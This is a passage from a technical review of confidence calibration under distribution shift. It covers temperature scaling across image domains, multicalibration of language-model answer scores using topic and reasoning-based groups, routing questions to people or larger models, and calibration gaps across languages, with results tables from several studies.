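In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether labelled data from additional domains could prevent such failures. On Office-Home, they trained a classifier on one image style, calibrated it on two others and tested it on the fourth, in all 12 possible arrangements. On DomainNet, a larger benchmark with six styles, they used two styles for training, three for calibration and one for testing, in 60 arrangements.

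All the methods use temperature scaling. The simplest fits one temperature to the pooled calibration domains. The others group the calibration images by feature similarity into eight or nine clusters and fit a temperature to each. A new image then receives either the temperature of the nearest cluster or one that linear regression predicts from the image's features. The table shows average ECE in the unseen style.

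| Source of the temperature | Office-Home ECE (%) | DomainNet ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No temperature scaling | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| Training domains only | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| Pooled calibration domains | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Nearest cluster | 6.98 | 6.44 |
| Regression on clusters | 6.94 | 9.34 |
| Labelled target data | 3.94 | 2.00 |

Most of the improvement came from the single pooled temperature, so the result is evidence for using more varied data, not for calibrating each domain separately. The pooled temperature likely helped partly because the classifier had not trained on the calibration domains, so it was probably overconfident there in the same way as in the target. A temperature fitted to the training domains instead reflects images that the classifier already handles well. The baseline in the second row also used fewer labels, because it had none from the calibration domains.

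The benefit depended on the target. With Art as the target on Office-Home, the pooled temperature lowered the ECE from 10.8% to 4.2%. With realistic photographs as the target, it raised the ECE from 6.1% to 7.5%, and on DomainNet from 11.2% to 13.4%. This fits the bound of Gong and colleagues. Under covariate shift, the average loss on the calibration domains differs from that in the target by at most

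√Var(w) × (root mean square loss on the calibration domains),

where w is the density ratio between the target and the calibration domains. Photographs are at one end of the range of styles, so drawings and paintings overlap with them less.

Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, isolated the value of treating domains separately. Their method has three steps:

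1. Fit a separate temperature to each calibration domain.
2. Label every image with its domain's temperature, and fit a linear regression that predicts this temperature from the network's features.
3. For a new image, predict a temperature from its features and use it to scale the classifier's outputs.

The methods need no domain label for a new image. The baseline was a single temperature fitted to the same data, so any difference in ECE comes from how the methods use the domains, not from extra labels. The table shows the average ECE across unseen domains for one standard network, ResNet-50.

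| Dataset | No scaling (%) | One temperature (%) | Multi-domain scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (photographs with artificial distortions) | 6.87 | 5.70 | 4.55 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 26.22 | 13.78 | 5.25 |
| GLDv2 (photographs of landmarks) | 11.36 | 10.75 | 9.76 |

Multi-domain scaling beat the single temperature for all ten combinations of dataset and network, though sometimes by as little as 0.15 percentage points. The large gain on RxRx1 came with only four calibration domains, each a different laboratory experiment, and held on average over 14 unseen experiments. The gain on GLDv2 was only one point with 30 calibration domains, so the number of domains alone does not determine the benefit.

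This is the most direct evidence that calibrating in several domains can improve calibration in a new one, but it does not test invariance. Temperature scaling never changes which class the model predicts, so a classifier that relies on a spurious feature still relies on it after scaling. The temperature also depends only on the image, so the method can correct for a visible shift, such as blur, but not for a concept shift that leaves the image unchanged.

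Gong and colleagues had already tried a regression from features to temperature, but it was no better than a single temperature on Office-Home and worse on DomainNet. They fitted it to only eight or nine data points, one for each cluster, while Yu and colleagues used every calibration image. The targets also differed, and a new laboratory experiment probably resembles earlier ones more than a photograph resembles a sketch. Neither study varied these two factors separately, so it is unclear which explains the conflicting results.

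### Training without domain labels

Zhang and colleagues developed a method for datasets that do not record which domain each case came from. It also needs no target data, but it assumes that shifts mostly affect the fine texture of an image and leave larger shapes intact. During training, the algorithm removes fine detail from some randomly chosen images, much as strong JPEG compression does. This can make the model underconfident on unfiltered images, so if an update would raise the calibration error on those images, the algorithm removes the part of the update responsible. This protects calibration on the source, at least for small updates, but does not guarantee calibration on the target.

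On Camelyon17, the new method had an ECE of 2.4% at the unseen hospital, compared with 12.2% after ordinary training. Mixup, a simpler method that trains a network on blends of two images, achieved much of the same gain, with an ECE of 2.6%. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the new method's ECE on this dataset was 1.1%. The new method's two results differ by more than the 0.2-point gap between it and Mixup, so it is uncertain which method is better calibrated.

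They also trained on three Office-Home styles and tested on the fourth:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | ECE after temperature scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.20 | 36.45 | 15.11 |
| Dual focal loss | 34.17 | 22.91 | 14.51 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 34.03 | 20.41 | 13.93 |

The second row is the fairest baseline because the new method also uses dual focal loss, which weights each case according to the model's confidence. Adding filtering and the check on updates lowered the ECE by a further 2.5 percentage points, or by 0.6 after temperature scaling. Ordinary training with temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the new method without temperature scaling. The best combination still had an ECE of 13.9% in the unseen style, compared with 3.0% in the training styles.

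Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues included CLOvE in their main comparisons, and Liu and colleagues tested the selection rule but did not train any models with the penalty. So there is still little evidence on whether CLOvE calibrates a classifier's scores in a new domain, as its theory suggests it would.

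## Confidence scores of language models

A language model can state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so developers want a score for the chance that a particular answer is correct. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) proposed multicalibration for this purpose in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*. Here X is the prompt and the model's response, and Y is 1 if the response is correct. The source is a collection of prompts with responses already marked right or wrong.

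A language model's confidence scores can be calibrated over all questions but miscalibrated on particular topics. For example, the scores can be too high for citations to theorems in functional analysis and too low for the capitals of US states.

### Groups built from text

The starting score can come from the language model itself. Detommaso and colleagues ask the model whether its answer is true, then divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

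Text has no columns for age or sex, so the developer has to construct the groups. One way is to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the prompts into clusters. Another is to ask the model yes/no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or is ambiguous. The boosting algorithm then corrects the scores as usual. The original version overfitted, so Detommaso and colleagues changed it to correct larger slices and to stop when the error on held-out data no longer fell.

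The tests covered four language models and six question-answering datasets. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, simple recalibration without groups gave most of the benefit of the improved multicalibration algorithm. It reduced the average squared error from 0.305 to 0.228, compared with 0.225 for the improved algorithm and 0.252 for the original one. The squared calibration error, averaged over 16 subject areas, fell from 0.091 to 0.027 with simple recalibration and to 0.023 with the improved algorithm.

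### Groups built from the model's reasoning

Many newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses this text to define further groups, one for each of ten yes/no questions about the reasoning. A second language model, Gemma4-31B, reads each chain of thought and answers the questions, which include whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty, treats at least two answers as plausible, retracts an earlier claim or checks a step independently.

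They found that topic groups can hide large errors. After calibration on topics, they looked at answers to held-out MMLU questions on computer security that had scores between 0.7 and 0.8. The average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the scores seemed right. But for answers where the reasoning had treated several options as plausible, the average score was 75.6% and the accuracy was only 50.0%. For the other 53 answers, the average score was 76.4% and the accuracy was 90.6%. These percentages imply that the first set had only 34 answers, but a difference of 40 percentage points is too large to be plausibly due to chance in a single comparison.

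The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The table shows the Brier score, which is the average squared error. The "constant" column shows the Brier score calculated by giving every answer the model's accuracy as its confidence score. "Recalibrated" scores are adjusted without using groups.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Constant | Raw | Recalibrated | Topic groups | Reasoning groups | Both |
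|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 0.139 | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.4% | 0.186 | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21.1% | 0.166 | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Using both kinds of group lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% compared with using topic groups alone. Calibration within topics stayed about the same.

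On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the recalibrated scores were hardly better than the constant, so the raw score contained very little information about which answers were right. Most of the final score's information about correctness came from the groups. A scorer that read the reasoning directly might do as well. Fedorova and colleagues discuss this alternative but report no comparison with it. They prefer groups partly because the correction works with any starting score and preserves calibration on topics.

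The gain does not depend entirely on the larger model's judgment. When Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning, adding the reasoning groups still lowered the Brier score on all four benchmarks. Groups based only on the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however" also lowered the score on all four, and achieved about 60% of the gain on every benchmark except PopQA.

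Adding groups can also make scores less accurate, however. Fedorova and colleagues give an example with three equally common cases, whose true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6 and starting scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. If the only group contains the first two cases, the algorithm ends with scores of 1, 0 and 0.2. If the developer adds a group containing all three cases, the algorithm first replaces both scores of 0.2 with the average outcome for those two cases, 0.8. All three scores are then 0.8, and the algorithm stops if the tolerance is loose. The average squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

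Unlike topics, reasoning groups can also separate two answers to the same question. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score that depends only on how hard a question is. Its ECE was 0.01, and it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 83% of the time, even though it would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same score. They found that most real methods are also poor at distinguishing answers with different meanings.

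### Topics and benchmarks left out of the fitting

A developer cannot list every topic users will ask about, so Fedorova and colleagues tested whether calibrating on reasoning groups alone also improves calibration within topics.

Calibration within topics improved to varying degrees without the use of topic groups. On PopQA, the squared calibration error in the worst topic fell from 0.436 with simple recalibration to 0.192, although using topic groups lowered it to 0.090. On MMLU-Pro, the average error over topics fell from 0.027 to 0.018, close to the 0.015 achieved with topic groups. On MMLU, the average hardly changed. This suggests that some errors depend more on how the model reasoned than on the subject. For instance, in all six MMLU topics examined closely, recalibrated scores were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. A single correction can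 therefore improve many topics, including unlisted ones.

The calibration data included questions on these topics but without topic labels, so the topics in this test were unlisted rather than new. Fedorova and colleagues also ran a harder test, fitting the predictor on one benchmark and applying it to another without refitting. The table shows the Brier score when they used both kinds of group.

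| Tested on | Raw | Constant | Fitted on MMLU | Fitted on MMLU-Pro | Fitted on TriviaQA | Fitted on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.139 | 0.112 | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.269 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.186 | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.168 | 0.337 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.212 |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.166 | 0.259 | 0.204 | 0.169 | 0.109 |

Combining reasoning groups with topic groups worked better than using topic groups alone in all 12 transfers, and using reasoning groups alone worked better still in 11 of them. Topics found in one benchmark may describe another benchmark's questions poorly, while the ten questions about reasoning keep the same meaning across benchmarks.

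The transferred scores beat the raw scores, a weak baseline, in 11 cases. They beat the constant in only seven, and in none of the three transfers to PopQA. A developer would need only a few labelled answers from the new benchmark to know the right constant. The failures probably reflect the large differences in accuracy between benchmarks. Qwen3-8B answers 83% of MMLU questions correctly and 21% of PopQA questions, so a predictor fitted on PopQA is likely to give scores that are too low on MMLU, where it did worse than no calibration.

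Fedorova and colleagues also applied the method to a different outcome, whether a response is unsafe. Adding ten reasoning groups to the topic groups barely changed the Brier score, from 0.107 to 0.106. Five more groups designed for safety lowered it to 0.102, but the squared calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 with topics alone to 0.106.

### Answering above a threshold

Systems often use confidence scores to decide whether to answer a question or pass it on to a person or a larger model. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and passing a question to a person, who always gets it right, has a loss of 0.3. If the scores are calibrated, the system should answer when its score is above 0.7, because the expected loss from answering is then below 0.3.

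Suppose the system gives every answer a score of 0.8. Of 1,000 questions, 900 are on general topics, where it is right 82% of the time, and 100 are on law, where it is right 62% of the time. It is right 800 times in total, so the score is calibrated overall. The system answers every question and makes 162 errors on general topics and 38 on law, for a total penalty of 200. If its scores were calibrated within each topic, it would pass on the law questions, for a penalty of 30 instead of 38, and the total would fall to 192.

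The loss is small because law questions are rare. If a law firm adopts the system and 600 of its 1,000 questions are on law, the system makes 72 + 228 = 300 errors, although its scores predict only 200. With scores calibrated by topic, the total loss would be 72 + 180 = 252. Changing the threshold would not help, because every answer has the same score, and passing on every question would also give a total loss of 300.

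The computer-security answers show how much the choice of groups can matter. With the same penalties, a system that uses the topic-calibrated scores would answer all 87 questions and get 22 wrong, including 17 of the 34 whose reasoning treated several answers as plausible. Passing on those 34 questions would lower the total penalty from 22 to 5 + 34 × 0.3 = 15.2.

A calibrated confidence score for a smaller model is not enough to decide which questions to pass to a larger one. The benefit of passing a question on is the larger model's chance of being right minus the smaller model's chance. Suppose the smaller model is right 40% of the time on two kinds of question, and the larger model is right 90% of the time on one kind and 40% on the other. Passing on the second kind gains nothing, but a score based only on the smaller model's chance of being right is the same for both kinds.

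### Routing across tasks and languages

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with pairs of small and larger models from three families, all with at most four billion parameters. The questions were in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system sends the larger model the questions where the small model's probabilities for its top two answers are closest. The table shows results when it sends half of the questions. The middle column is the chance that a question the larger model would correct has a lower confidence score than one it would not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

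| Task | Finding correctable errors | Accuracy gain over random choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 0.705 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 0.612 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 0.510 | −1.0 to 1.1 |

On the knowledge and reasoning task, even the 20% of answers with the highest confidence scores were wrong 63% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The larger model could have corrected 15% to 18% of all answers, but the confidence scores did not identify which ones. A developer who tested this system only on topic classification would greatly overestimate how well it works on reasoning questions.

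The system also sent questions to the larger model at different rates depending on their language. When it sent half of all questions, the rates for two languages differed by up to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest rate on average, at 44%. Giving every language the same quota raised the average accuracy in English by 1.35 points and lowered it in the other languages by 0.26 to 0.56 points.

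Setting equal quotas across languages is a different goal from calibrating scores within each language. A system with calibrated scores would rightly hand off more questions in languages where the small model is weaker. Hossen and colleagues used raw confidence, so their study shows what can go wrong without calibration, but not how much multicalibration would help.

The calibration of raw confidence differs widely between languages. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages. These figures are doubtful, because some of LLaMA3's reported Brier scores seem too low for calibration errors this large. But six of the other seven families were also worse calibrated outside English. The gap was only 1.6 percentage points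 for Qwen3, whose training data covered 119 languages.

The direction of the error also varied by model. LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English, so a system with one confidence threshold would decline too many questions. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English, so such a system would answer too many.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy treats each language as a group. They found that, in many languages, confidence read from one of the network's later middle layers was better calibrated than confidence read from the last layer. Their method averages the better-calibrated layers for each language and then recalibrates that language separately. It improved calibration in all the models they tested, but it needs labelled questions in each language.

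Another approach trains the language model to state its own confidence. In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), the model states one probability before reasoning and another after answering. Training scores the first against the share of sampled answers to that question that are correct, and the second against whether the particular answer is correct. A system could use the first to choose a model and the second to decide whether to show the answer. On a mathematics benchmark, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than with the best method that states only one probability. The method also had the best ECE and Brier score on two of the three benchmarks outside the training distribution. It does not train the model to be calibrated within groups.

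### When ordinary training is enough

A separate multicalibration step uses labelled data that could have gone into training. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the step is worthwhile by running multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two image and two language datasets. The study defined 10 to 20 groups for each dataset and measured the calibration error in the group where it was highest.

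On tabular data, simple neural networks were already so well calibrated within groups that multicalibration did not improve them. Models that were calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. Ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration, with far less computation and no settings to tune. Multicalibration helped most with initially poorly calibrated models and with large image and language models. The largest language model tested had 90 million parameters, about one-ninetieth the size of Qwen3-8B.

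*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) gives a theoretical reason why large networks can be multicalibrated. Correcting a miscalibrated group lowers the squared error, so if a network is large enough to represent such corrections and its error is already close to the lowest possible, it cannot have large calibration gaps left. Hansen and colleagues caution that this kind of proof assumes an idealised training procedure. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites their finding that, on some tasks, isotonic regression gives better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate step.

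Results from Meta are more favourable to multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that the company uses in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. The developer lists features instead of groups. In each round, the algorithm trains decision trees on these features and the current score, so the trees can find regions where the score is wrong. It stops when the error on held-out data rises.

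Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, a simple recalibration that uses only the score, in live tests of 27 models. MCGrad was significantly better for 24. In offline tests on 120 other models, it lowered the ECE for 86%, with a median reduction of 54%. They examined some of the worst results and found that most came from mistakes in setting up the data, including drawing training and test sets from different populations.

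On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. These results probably differ from Hansen and colleagues' because MCGrad started from a logistic regression, which leaves many errors for trees to correct, and was tested on many more groups. The models at Meta were yes/no classifiers, so their success is not direct evidence about confidence scores for language models' answers. MCGrad also uses features that Platt scaling ignores, so some of its advantage may come from extra information, as with the reasoning groups.

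### Where the shift theorems stop

Scores that are multicalibrated on topics stay calibrated if, for example, users start asking more about law and less about history, while the questions and answers within each topic stay similar. The theorems on covariate shift cover this case because the density ratio is constant within each topic.

Other changes are harder to cover because new prompts may involve subjects or formats that never occurred in the source, so overlap fails. Detommaso and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only for prompts distributed like those in the calibration set, and not for prompts designed to cause errors.

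Density ratios are also difficult to estimate for text. Almost every long prompt is unique, so the developer has to estimate the ratio from an embedding or a list of labels, which may omit relevant information. If a classifier can distinguish old prompts from new ones 99% of the time, the average of |w − 1| over the source is at least 0.99 × 4 − 2 = 1.96, out of a possible 2. The two distributions overlap by at most 2%, so a reweighted estimate would rely on very few of the old prompts.

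Updating the language model can cause a concept shift, which reweighting cannot correct. Detommaso and colleagues note that once the prompt and answer are fixed, the answer may be either right or wrong. Its chance of being right given the full text would then stay the same after an update, unless the facts change. But the predictor uses only a starting score and some group labels, and an update can change how often answers with the same score and labels are right. For example, answers with a certain score and certain reasoning labels might be right 50% of the time before an update and 70% afterwards.

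Further training can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Fedorova and colleagues' method does not require the reasoning to accurately describe how the model reached its answer, but it does require phrases such as expressions of doubt to keep the same relation to errors. They avoid rewarding the model for omitting such expressions by not using the calibrated scores to train it, but a developer may still train it for other reasons.

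Labels for answers are often much quicker to obtain than five-year recurrence rates, so a developer can label a new sample after each update and refit the predictor. In all 12 of Fedorova and colleagues' transfers, a predictor fitted on the new benchmark's own labels, using both kinds of group, had a lower Brier score than the transferred predictor.
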